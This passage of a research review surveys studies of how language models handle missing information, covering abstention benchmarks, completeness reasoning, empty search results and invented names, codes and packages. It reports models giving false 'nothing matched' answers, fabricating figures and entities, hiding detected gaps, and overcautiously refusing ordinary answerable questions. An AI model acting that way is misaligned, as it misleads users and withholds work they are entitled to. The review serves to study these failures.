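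When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had abstained from answering a puzzle, the models replied at least 94.6% of the time that the puzzle was objectively unanswerable, even though every puzzle had an answer. So a reply of "unknown" may mean that the record doesn't settle the question, or only that the model failed to work it out.

The models' "Unknown" answers were still informative. On 600 other puzzles that the facts left open, the models chose "Unknown" 85.1% of the time. How far a user can trust that answer depends on how common such puzzles are. If half of all puzzles are open, an "Unknown" answer is right 71% of the time, but if only one in ten is open, it is right 22% of the time.

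A high abstention rate on undetermined questions shows little unless the model abstains much less often on similar answerable questions. In RealFin's last version, "none of the above" is always correct, so a model that tends to pick that option regardless of the question will score well. AbstentionBench is less exposed to this problem because it includes answerable questions, and most models rarely abstained on them. But some models may have scored low on it because the prompts didn't mention abstaining. When Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions about when to abstain, the models abstained more often, and mistaken abstentions didn't increase much.

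The size of the effect also varies between models. In Google's Gemma family, training to follow instructions made the smaller models choose "Unknown" much more often, but it had little effect on the two largest. The 34.5% figure may not apply to the leading commercial models, which are far larger than any of the Gemma models tested.

### Detecting a gap and mentioning it

A model may answer an undetermined question because it didn't detect the gap, or because it detected the gap but didn't mention it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tried to separate these two failures. They sampled 1,000 questions from a dataset whose annotators had labelled 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because there are film versions from 1982, 1999 and 2014. The missing fact here is which film the user means, and it varies across the possible worlds.

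Su and Cardie asked ten models each question in the normal way, and separately asked them whether the question was ambiguous. The table gives results, in per cent, for six of the models when the prompt contained no supporting passages.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions that led to a request for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
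| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |

When asked, most of the models judged over half of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, but none requested clarification for even 5% of them. The models also rarely refused to answer. When Su and Cardie added relevant Wikipedia passages to the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of clarification requests fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, although such passages can't show which film the user means.

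Su and Cardie describe this as "knowing but not showing", but the middle column suggests that the models were worse at detecting ambiguity than the phrase implies. Qwen2.5-14B judged 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Even for the best of the ten models by this measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference was only 24 percentage points. The study shows that models rarely asked for clarification, but in some cases this was because they had not detected the ambiguity.

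Li and Gu's experiment gives better evidence that a model can detect a gap but not mention it in its answer, because they examined the reasoning the model wrote before answering. They gave 404 unanswerable questions to Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model. A judge first read only the question and the reasoning, and found that the reasoning identified a missing premise or a similar flaw for nearly four in five questions. In 42.7% of those cases, the model still gave an unsupported answer.

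The model answered about 53 of every 100 unanswerable questions. In about 34 of those, or roughly two thirds, it had already identified the problem but answered anyway. Adding a two-sentence instruction to answer if possible and otherwise abstain raised its abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 47% to 75%. The model abstained on fewer than 1% of the answerable questions.

Li and Gu also trained the model, using only the payphone problem, to behave as if it had been given the instruction even when it hadn't. After ten training steps, it abstained on 86% of unanswerable questions, including questions about history and graduate-level science. The share of detected gaps where it answered anyway fell from 42.7% to 4.5%. Training on a version of the problem with the missing rate restored didn't improve abstention. This is strong evidence that the missing premise caused the change, and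 that this model already had most of the ability it needed. The training also slightly reduced accuracy on answerable questions, from 90.6% to 87.1%.

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked for a similar gap inside models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used impossible maths and code questions, such as the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. A single direction in the models' internal activations separated impossible questions from answerable ones before the models wrote anything. Strengthening or weakening the activity along this direction made the models more or less likely to point out the problem. The information was therefore present and could affect the output, but without this intervention it often didn't. The result may not carry over to the payphone problem, which has a different answer in each possible world, because the questions tested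 here have no answer in any.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Many of the models in these experiments are small or old. Tests of newer frontier models suggest that they answer without enough evidence less often, at least when the prompt explicitly offers a way to abstain.

*EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents that answer questions about changes on land by examining satellite images. Agents can answer "insufficient evidence" to any question, and this is the correct answer to 12 of them. Each model attempted these 12 questions three times, for a total of 36 runs. Ten models abstained in at least 30 runs, Kimi K2.5 in 20, and Gemini 3 Flash in five.

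Some of the new models also abstained when they could have answered. On questions that had a known answer and required the model to recognise something, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 38.8% of runs and GPT-6.1 Terra in 42.9%. They usually stopped after two or three tool calls, mostly without opening an image. GPT-6 Astra abstained all three times on 25 of these questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. When an agent that gathers its own evidence answers "insufficient evidence", it may just not have looked far enough.

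Twelve questions are too few for a precise comparison of models. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, which shows that a high abstention rate can be misleading. Wilcox and colleagues gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, always with an option to abstain, and then replaced each correct answer with a wrong one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of questions even when the correct answer was listed. Its rate rose by 11.1 percentage points when that answer was removed, the largest increase of any model, compared with an average of only 5.05 points. The test removed no premises and the models had to answer from memory, so the results are better evidence of what they know about the Arctic than of how they handle incomplete records.

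*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also removed the correct answers from multiple-choice questions, including some about passages the model could read. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate of false answers, 17% on one reading test and 21% on another. Its rate was 54% on a test of medical questions with images. The Qwen models in the study answered at least 90% of the unanswerable questions on every test.

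The older failure has therefore shrunk most clearly for frontier models that can choose "insufficient evidence". None of these three tests measured how often such models fill in missing information without saying so when a user asks an ordinary question and doesn't mention abstaining. Su and Cardie found almost no requests for clarification in that situation.

### Sensible defaults and stated assumptions

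Users often want a model to fill a gap, though these experiments mostly treat doing so as a mistake. Tsvilodub and colleagues, who trained models to abstain more, note that real requests are often vague and that models should abstain only in critical cases. An assistant that asked about every ambiguity would be tiresome to use. Someone who asks who played Annie, for example, may prefer an actor's name and the year of the film to a question about which film they mean.

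RealFin's results give this view some support. On English questions with a missing condition, the general-purpose models matched the reference answer 88% of the time, so their default assumptions were usually the ones the question writers had in mind. But the models chose from only a few options, so real users' intentions may be harder to guess.

A default is unacceptable for the dog's prescription. A 10 kg dog needs 50 mg and a 30 kg dog needs 150 mg, so there is no sensible weight to assume. A mistake could harm the dog, and the owner can easily supply its weight. A default is more reasonable when one possibility is much more likely than the others, a mistake would do little harm, and asking would take more effort than correcting the answer later.

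A model can often use a default and still give a certain answer by stating its assumption. "If the first sixteen minutes cost 25 cents each, the call costs $8" is true whatever the opening rate is, while "The call costs $8" is false unless that rate is 25 cents. The conditional answer is just as helpful to a user for whom the assumption is right, and it lets any other user correct the assumption. The formula 16x + 4, where x is the opening rate in dollars, is more useful still because it gives the cost for any opening rate. It also preserves the link between the answer and the missing value, as Toussaint and colleagues require of certain answers in databases.

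Stating an assumption helps only if it affects the answer and the user or program receiving the answer takes it into account. The model must also make clear where the assumption came from. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that replied that it couldn't determine Jones's total takings without a price. When the question began "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", the model multiplied by 14 and answered $42, which is correct if the user meant the price as an assumption. But when similar questions accompanied a text, models sometimes wrote that the passage stated a figure that was only in the question, turning an assumption into a false statement about the record.

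Most of the tests above can't measure how well models state their assumptions. A model can't state an assumption in a multiple-choice answer. Su and Cardie's scoring counts a reply that begins "Assuming you mean the 1982 film" as a plain answer, because it contains neither a refusal nor a question. AbstentionBench's broader definition could count the same reply as an abstention.

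## Experiments on when a missing entry justifies the answer no

When a record omits a fact, the right answer is sometimes "no" instead of "unknown". Suppose someone asks whether a conference published any paper with "calibrated retrieval" in its title. If the official index of the whole conference has no such title, the answer is "no". If the only record available is the top 20 results of a keyword search, and no such title is among them, the answer is "unknown". It is also "unknown" if the record is a complete index of the main track, because such a paper may have appeared in another track.

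A missing entry therefore justifies "no" only if the record lists everything within the scope of the question.

### Completeness statements

Under the closed-world assumption, the answer for any missing fact is "no", while under the open-world assumption it is "unknown". Neither suits a large knowledge base such as Wikidata, which volunteers edit, because it is complete on some topics and very incomplete on others. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) surveys ways to apply the closed-world assumption to one part of such a knowledge base and the open-world assumption to the rest. The main one is a completeness statement, which declares that the knowledge base contains every fact of a certain kind.

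In one example, a knowledge base lists eight people whom Marie Curie advised and two awards that she won. If a completeness statement covers the people she advised, she certainly did not advise Louis de Broglie, who is not on the list. If no statement covers her awards, she may have won awards that are not listed. A known total can also show whether a list is complete. If she won 37 awards, the list of two is incomplete, and if she advised eight people, the list of eight is complete.

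Darari, Razniewski and Nutt (2014), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap between RDF and SPARQL using Completeness Statements*, connected these statements to certain answers. A completeness statement rules out the possible worlds that add facts to the part it covers, and so it can create new certain answers. Their example is a source that is complete for Oscar winners but not for people with tattoos:

| Question | Are the people found certain answers? | Could anyone else be an answer? |
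|---|---|---|
| Who won an Oscar? | yes | no |
| Who won an Oscar and has a tattoo? | yes | yes |
| Who has a tattoo and did not win an Oscar? | yes | yes |
| Who won an Oscar and has no tattoo? | no | no |

The third and fourth questions both contain a "not", but only the third has certain answers. Someone with a recorded tattoo and no recorded Oscar has no Oscar in any possible world, because the completeness statement would require the record to list it. The tattoo list can be incomplete, because finding another tattooed person would not change the answer about this one. In general, the people found are certain answers if the record is complete for whatever the question negates, at least among people who meet the question's other conditions.

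Completeness statements can also be combined with the facts in the record. Darari, Razniewski and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment*, imagine a space mission whose recorded crew is Tony and Ted. The record lists one child for Tony, Toby, and none for Ted. If it is complete for the crew and for both men's children, Ted has no children and Toby is the crew's only child. Deciding in general whether such statements guarantee a complete answer is Π₂ᵖ-complete, which most researchers believe is harder than the coNP-complete problems described earlier.

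Few documents formally state what they cover completely, so readers usually have to judge completeness from the wording. Most readers of "Marie Curie brought her daughters Irène and Eve to school" would conclude that she had no other daughters, although the sentence doesn't rule them out. Razniewski and colleagues describe classifiers trained to judge whether a text mentions every item of a given kind. The classifiers' F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into one figure out of 100, were only 45 to 75.

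### Pairs that differ only in completeness

*When Absence Is Evidence* tests whether language models can tell when a missing entry justifies the answer "no". Its benchmark, CROWN-QA, has 2,500 pairs of synthetic records. The records in each pair share a question and contain the same facts, none of which supports a "yes". The right answer is "no" for the record that is complete for the scope of the question and "unknown" for the one that is not.

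One question is whether MLConf 2025, an invented conference, published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title. Two records list the same three titles, but one labels the list the proceedings' "master index" and the other labels it their "highlights digest". Other questions cover student records, grant eligibility, reasons not to give a drug, and legal rules.

In half of the pairs, the second record is partial. In the other half, it is complete for the wrong scope, like the main-track index. The records also signal their completeness in four ways:

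- **Explicit:** the text uses words such as "this is the complete list".
- **Paraphrased:** the text uses an equivalent, such as "the official registry of all" items of some kind.
- **Implied:** only the type of source gives a clue, as with the master index and the highlights digest.
- **Misleading:** the text prominently mentions a complete source, but this does not establish that the facts shown cover the question.

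The paper calls it over-closure when a model answers "no" but the record is not complete for the question, and under-closure when the model answers "unknown" but the record is complete. The table gives both error rates, in per cent, for a plain prompt that did not explain when "no" is justified.

| Model | Unjustified "no" | Needless "unknown" | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37.2 | 21.6 | 42.8 |
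| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8 | 11.8 | 47.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0 | 0.9 | 23.2 |

Gemma got slightly fewer pairs right than the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each record. Its low rate of needless "unknown" answers doesn't show skill, because it answered "no" to most records of both kinds.

All three models did worse with partial records than with records that were complete for the wrong scope. Haiku got 69.0% of the wrong-scope pairs right but 26.1% of the partial pairs, and Gemma got 44.2% and 2.1%.

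The models did worst when only the type of source implied that the record was partial. Across the four main prompts, they correctly answered "unknown" for 0% to 27.9% of these records and "no" for 82.4% to 100% of the matching complete records. A model that ignored the type of source would answer "no" equally often to both, and these models nearly did. Haiku showed the largest difference under any prompt, answering "no" to 99.4% of the complete records and 81.7% of the partial ones. Under five of the seven prompts, Gemma answered "no" to every record of both kinds.

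The labels come from the settings that generated the records, not from human readers, and some are debatable. A master index that "lists these paper titles" might list others as well, and a whole conference with only three papers would be odd, so a careful reader could defend answering "unknown" for some records labelled complete. Debatable labels do not explain the models' most common error, though, because answering "no" from a highlights digest is much harder to defend.

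### Rules, reasoning and certificates

*When Absence Is Evidence* also tested six other prompts. Four stated the rule that the answer "no" requires a record that is complete for the exact scope of the question. Three of those four each added an instruction to reason step by step, to answer "unknown" when unsure, or to review a first answer and correct it if necessary.

The last two prompts asked for a completeness certificate instead of a label. The model had to write the scope of the question, then what the record covers and how completely, and finally "true" or "false" to indicate whether the record is complete for the question. A program turned "true" into "no" and "false" into "unknown". One of the prompts also asked the model to reason first.

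Each cell below gives the rate of unjustified "no" answers, then the rate of needless "unknown" answers, in per cent.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.2 / 21.6 | 40.8 / 11.8 | 76.0 / 0.9 |
| Rule | 26.9 / 13.2 | 13.3 / 19.6 | 44.6 / 5.4 |
| Rule and step-by-step reasoning | 27.9 / 4.4 | 12.4 / 7.8 | 24.8 / 4.9 |
| Rule and "unknown" when unsure | 13.0 / 30.6 | 12.1 / 21.7 | 31.0 / 6.8 |
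| Rule and self-check | 8.8 / 42.3 | 16.6 / 13.1 | 51.8 / 2.0 |
| Certificate | 20.4 / 14.0 | 13.3 / 11.0 | 55.6 / 1.9 |
| Certificate and step-by-step reasoning | 24.6 / 4.0 | 17.6 / 6.6 | 40.3 / 1.6 |

The paper concludes that prompting mostly moves errors from one kind to the other. The instruction to answer "unknown" when unsure fits this conclusion very well. It halved Qwen's unjustified "no" answers but more than doubled its needless "unknown" answers, and the share of pairs Qwen got right fell from 60.0% to 56.6%. Self-checking pushed Qwen further towards "unknown" and Gemma towards "no".

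The conclusion understates the benefit of stating the rule and asking for reasoning. Compared with the plain prompt, this combination reduced both kinds of error for Qwen and Haiku. It raised the share of pairs with both answers correct to 68.1% for Qwen, 79.8% for Haiku and 70.9% for Gemma.

But the gains depended on how the record indicated whether it was complete. When the wording was explicit or paraphrased, every model got at least 94% of the complete–partial pairs right with the rule and reasoning. When the only indication was the type of source, no model got more than 15.1% right, and adding reasoning to the rule made Qwen and Haiku slightly worse at recognising the partial records. The models could apply the rule, but they rarely treated a digest or an activity feed as partial unless this was stated in the text.

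Qwen and Haiku got more pairs correct with certificates than with the rule alone, but Gemma got fewer. On partial records that misleadingly mentioned a complete source, reasoning before the certificate lowered accuracy by 37.2 percentage points for Haiku and 29.8 for Qwen, but raised it by 19.9 for Gemma.

A script then found the first part of each wrong certificate that was incorrect:

| Model | Wrong certificates | Scope of the question | What the record covers | Only the final judgement |
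|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 858 | 24.4% | 50.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 606 | 23.9% | 45.4% | 30.7% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 1,438 | 26.7% | 72.0% | 1.3% |

In the wrong certificates, the model most often described the question correctly but misdescribed what the record covered. But in over a quarter of those from Qwen and Haiku, both descriptions were adequate and the final judgement contradicted them. A reader can see such contradictions in a certificate but not in a bare "no". The certificate may not show how the model reached its answer, because a model can write the description to fit a conclusion it has already formed.

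### Conference proceedings and drug labels

CROWN-QA also has 533 sets of extracts from real documents, 266 from conference proceedings and 267 from American drug labels. Each set has three extracts and one question about whether an exact phrase occurs. None of the extracts contains the phrase. One question is whether "Impaired Renal Function" occurs in Section 5 of the label for atropine. The first extract is the whole of Section 5, so the answer is "no". The second is only subsection 5.2, and the third is a summary of highlights with a notice that it does not contain all the information readers need, so neither shows whether the phrase occurs in Section 5.

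For the proceedings, the three extracts are a full index of two collections of papers, a full index of one of them, and a list of only some titles from both. With the rule and step-by-step reasoning, the models gave these shares of correct answers, in per cent:

| Model | Full index ("no") | One collection ("unknown") | Some titles ("unknown") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.7 | 99.6 | 66.5 |
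| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 27.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100.0 | 93.6 | 3.4 |

Partial lists were again the hardest, though much less so for Qwen. When Qwen wrote certificates, it was right on 91.7% of the partial lists and 93.2% of the full indexes, so even a small model can sometimes tell the two apart well. Haiku and Gemma, also writing certificates, were right on only 12.0% and 1.9% of the partial lists. Qwen got every partial list right when given only the rule, but that score is misleading because it answered "unknown" to every extract from the proceedings.

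The drug labels were easier, and with the rule and reasoning, every model was right on at least 85% of each kind of extract. The labels have numbered sections with visible boundaries, and the highlights include a warning that they are incomplete. This matches the synthetic results, where explicit wording helped a great deal.

These experiments cover three small or mid-sized models and only two kinds of real document. The item asked about is never in the record, so the experiments do not test for the more common mistake of overlooking an entry that is there.

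### Completeness declared in the prompt

*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) tested whether models correctly apply explicit statements about a record's completeness, so that they don't have to infer it from the wording. In one scenario, a software service may go live if it has passed its tests and has approval. The record shows that it passed but doesn't mention approval. The prompt declares the record open (possibly incomplete), closed (complete), or closed only for listed kinds of fact. The correct answer to whether the service may go live is "unknown" in the open version and "false" in the closed one. It is also "false" in the third version, because the list includes permission to go live.

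Each of the 320 scenarios appears in all three versions, and in 192 of them the right answer depends on the version. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs. The last column covers questions about a kind of fact that the third version declares complete, where the right answer is "false".

| Model | All questions | All three versions right, in the 192 scenarios | "False" when part of the record is closed |
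|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2 | 18.2 | 4.5 |
| Mistral Small | 80.4 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3 | 68.8 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6 | 77.4 | 62.2 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6 | 78.5 | 57.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

Most of these models handle missing facts much less well than the first column suggests. A model that treats every missing fact the same way scores 70% across all questions but gets none of the 192 scenarios right in all three versions.

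Both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium correctly answered "unknown" whenever the relevant part of the record was open, but often gave the same answer when it was closed. This was the main error, and it is the opposite of the one in CROWN-QA. When asked to approve, deny or request more information, these three models made a needless request in 21% to 23% of the cases where completeness justified a denial.

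The two benchmarks suggest that a model's errors depend on how it gets information about completeness. The models tested on CROWN-QA too readily assumed that a source was complete when it merely looked official or gave no warning, while most of those tested by Belardinelli and colleagues made too little use of a formal declaration of completeness. Llama 4 Maverick's near-perfect score shows that language models can apply such declarations. The benchmarks tested different models, so they don't show that one model makes both errors, and neither included the leading models of late 2026.

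### Empty search results

An agent that searches a database can reach a wrong answer even if the database is complete, because an empty result may mean that the search failed. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial people-search service in which a search for the seniority level "vp" returned 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president", a term the service doesn't recognise, returned no results and no error message.

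They gave twelve models ordinary tasks that used such services, and 94 attempts ended with an empty result. In 41% of these, the model told the user that nothing matched, which was false, and in 28% it did so without any hedge. In another 12% it made up a figure. The models tried a different search term in 11 attempts, and none of these found the missing data. When the service returned real data, the models did not claim that nothing existed, so the empty results caused the false answers. (The researchers are affiliated with the company that provided access to the services.)

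Newer models can fail differently when a search finds nothing. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the passages that answered a set of factual questions from a search index. The search tool reported that it had found nothing reliable and that the index might not contain the information. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained only 3.2% of the time. They usually answered from what they had learned in training and were right on 39% of the questions. Because the questions asked for names and other facts, the experiment doesn't measure how often such models wrongly answer "no".

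One remedy, proposed in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), is to record whether a search worked but found nothing, failed, or returned out-of-date information. A failed search never counts as "no". A successful but empty search counts as "no" only if the designers have decided that it should, based on what they know about how complete the source is.

Even then, the agent has to search in the right place. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, built a simulated company with records spread over nine systems and asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro whether certain events had happened. In one case the model answered that nobody had created a particular page. The page existed, but the model had never opened it. Two other language models, which saw only the question and the answer, rated the answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. The answer was fluent and named plausible documents, but only the log of the agent's searches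 could show that the agent had no basis for answering no.

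## Tests and case reports of invented people, works and identifiers

Sometimes a record guarantees that something exists without naming it. Suppose a hospital has the rule that every ward has a head nurse, and its records name the head nurses of wards 1 and 2 but not of ward 3. It follows that ward 3 has a head nurse, but not who that is. Database systems can apply such rules with a procedure called the chase, which adds the rows that the rules require and puts a marked null wherever a rule doesn't supply a value:

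| Ward | Head nurse |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ms Adams |
| 2 | Mr Okoro |
| 3 | x |

The question "Does ward 3 have a head nurse?" has the certain answer yes, but "Who is it?" has no certain answer. The null x is still useful because other rows can use it to refer to the same unknown nurse.

A language model asked for the nurse's name may reply "Maria Lopez". Plausible guesses typically replace certain answers in this way. The nurse certainly exists, but the name is a guess, and if no nurse has that name, Maria Lopez is a fabricated entity. Naïve evaluation would leave x, the placeholder for the unknown name, out of its answer, whereas the model's reply contains a name indistinguishable from one in the record.

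Conversely, a user may ask about a made-up name, and the model may invent facts about it. Many tests take this form because researchers can make up such names in bulk.

### Questions about things that do not exist

For *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) made 8,000 names by recombining words from the real names of living things and medicines. One prompt asked about an animal called Penapis lusitanica. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, and used web searches to check that none existed. Another model judged whether each reply treated the invented item as real, and its judgments matched those of human judges about 95% of the time.

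GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined names and 19% of the invented businesses, events and products. Llama 3.1 405B did best of the 13 models, all from 2024 or earlier, accepting 11% and 2%. But it also refused 57% of ordinary questions based on Wikipedia, compared with 4% for GPT-4o, so some of its success came from refusing questions in general.

Jung and Gonen (2026) built a larger set of 62,411 names for *PhantomBench*. They spliced words to make terms such as "entermolecule chemistry", and combined common patterns with rarer words to make events and works such as "Battle for Wagner". In some prompts they asked whether the thing existed, and in others they assumed it did and asked what it was, when it began or where it happened. They counted every reply except an abstention as a hallucination. The table gives the hallucination rates, in per cent, for made-up events, works and places.

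| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.0 | 15.9 | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7 | 18.9 | 10.8 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0 | 30.8 | 14.3 | 27.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 38.0 | 25.7 | 34.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium reasoning | 3.9 | 57.7 | 38.0 | 67.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |

These models were much better at denying that a made-up thing existed than at declining to describe it. GPT-OSS confirmed the existence of only 4% of the made-up things, yet gave a location for 68%. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than the older Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four questions. Jung and Gonen did not test the leading commercial models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

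The scoring rule is too strict for some of the made-up technical terms, such as "levamisole dermatitis". It counts a reply as a hallucination if the model explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by levamisole. But levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis means skin inflammation, so that reading is correct even if nobody has used the phrase before.

The scoring is also too lenient on replies that abstain but still make false claims. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that 11 (17%) contained false claims about something related. Qwen 3 8B, for example, replied that the "Delta Air train crash" did not seem to be a well-documented event, then described a 2017 incident that had not happened.

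The label "non-existent" also depends on a closed-world assumption. Jung and Gonen treated a name as made up if it did not appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. In later checks on part of the set, a web search suggested that 4.6% of the names might exist, and 6.9% had a variant in use. Removing these names did not change the findings.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on how firmly models hold beliefs, uses invented names of cities, drugs and diseases, generated letter by letter to follow the spelling patterns of real ones. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of test questions that are identical except that one contains a real name and the other a fictional name of the same type, so the rest of the wording can't explain a difference between the replies.

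All these tests measure whether a model recognises a name, which is different from whether the thing exists. Jung and Gonen compared the made-up names with real ones that occurred at most 15 times in their document collection. Models that abstained more on the made-up names also tended to abstain more on the rare real ones (correlation 0.78), while the correlation with common names was 0.31. A model that declines to describe an invented disease may therefore also decline to describe a real but obscure one.

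### Signals of familiarity inside models

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this recognition inside small open models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. They used the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model correctly stated at least two facts about it, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then applied a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at any time.

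Some components were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four kinds of name. For example, one responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to "Turquoise Submarine". The clearest signals were in the model's middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed these signals while the chat version of the smallest Gemma 2 model responded to 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, the model refused nearly every time, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the "unknown" signal, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the "known" signal reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the two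 larger models they tested.

These interventions are good evidence that the signals help cause refusals. Ferrando and colleagues also proposed part of the mechanism. To recall a fact, the model first combines the parts of the name, and later components called attention heads then copy the relevant fact to the place where the answer begins. A strong "unknown" signal makes those heads attend less to the name, so they retrieve less from it.

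Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, the model declines to answer by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses that default. The made-up name Michael Batkin does not suppress it, but when the researchers artificially activated the signals for a known answer, the model replied that Batkin played chess.

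This mechanism can misfire when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Tests with made-up names can't reveal this error, because the names are all unfamiliar.

Ferrando and colleagues found a different signal that might help with such cases. Among questions that a Gemma chat model had answered instead of refusing, one component was more active before wrong answers. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is useful as a warning but far too weak to guarantee that an answer is correct.

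Later work shows that training can weaken a model's distinction between real and invented things. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained 25 versions of a model, each on documents that confidently presented one false fact. It then compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as completions of the sentence "It is" about minerals, rivers, companies and other things. The probability of "real" stayed at about 95% for real things, but rose on average from under 3% to about 33% for invented ones. Putting the false material in the prompt instead had a smaller effect.

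### Invented columns and medical codes

A complete catalogue lets anyone check whether a thing exists, regardless of how familiar it is to the model. Every database has such a catalogue of its tables and columns. In *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to translate 500 questions into SQL for the TPC-H benchmark database, without giving it the table and column names. Of the resulting queries, 488 failed to run. In a sample of 50 failures, 41 used a table or column that did not exist, seven referred to a real column in the wrong table, and two used the syntax of another database system.

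As with the missing nurse, a question about when customers placed their orders implies that some column holds the dates, but not that its name is O_ORDERDATE. A model that isn't given the column names has to guess, and may write ORDERDATE, which is a sensible name but doesn't match any column.

Mishra and colleagues then put the real names in the prompt and had a program check the columns in each query against the catalogue. Only 13 queries still failed to run, and 313 returned the right result. The other 174 ran but returned a wrong result, most often because they grouped the data incorrectly. These errors are harder to notice than the original ones because the user gets a normal-looking table instead of an error message. Nearly all the improvement came from showing the model the names, since 310 queries were right with a handwritten list of names and no checking program.

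Medical codes show how much an existence check can miss. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, marked phrases in hospital discharge summaries and asked three models for the matching codes in SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms. Their figures imply this breakdown, in per cent of the codes that each model gave:

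| Model | No such code | Real code, but wrong | Right code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3 | 55.9 | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 41.1 | 45.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3 | 41.9 | 38.8 |

Looking up each code in the vocabulary would remove the errors in the first column but leave the far more numerous errors in the second. When the models instead had to choose from five real codes retrieved by a search, they almost never invented codes. Even then, their labels matched the reference labels far less well than an older dictionary-based system's labels did.

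The second column is less reliable than the first. Born and colleagues work for a company that sells a competing product, and many of the reference codes came from that company's software. Another expert might therefore accept some of the codes they counted as wrong. The first column doesn't depend on the reference codes, but it includes retired codes and codes from other countries' editions, because Born and colleagues counted every code missing from the March 2025 US edition.

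### Invented software packages

Programmers install shared software, called packages, by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and wait for someone to install the package, a practice known as slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming requests each and checked the package names in their replies against the live registries. All figures in the table are percentages.

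| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Replies with an invented package | Replies with no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 18.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.8 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.0 | 2.2 | 31.5 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst rate in the first column and the best in the second, because nearly a third of its replies contained no usable code and therefore no packages. Spracklen and colleagues earlier studied models from 2023 and 2024 and found average rates of 5.2% of mentions for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The best models have hardly improved by this measure, but DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, has caught up with the commercial ones.

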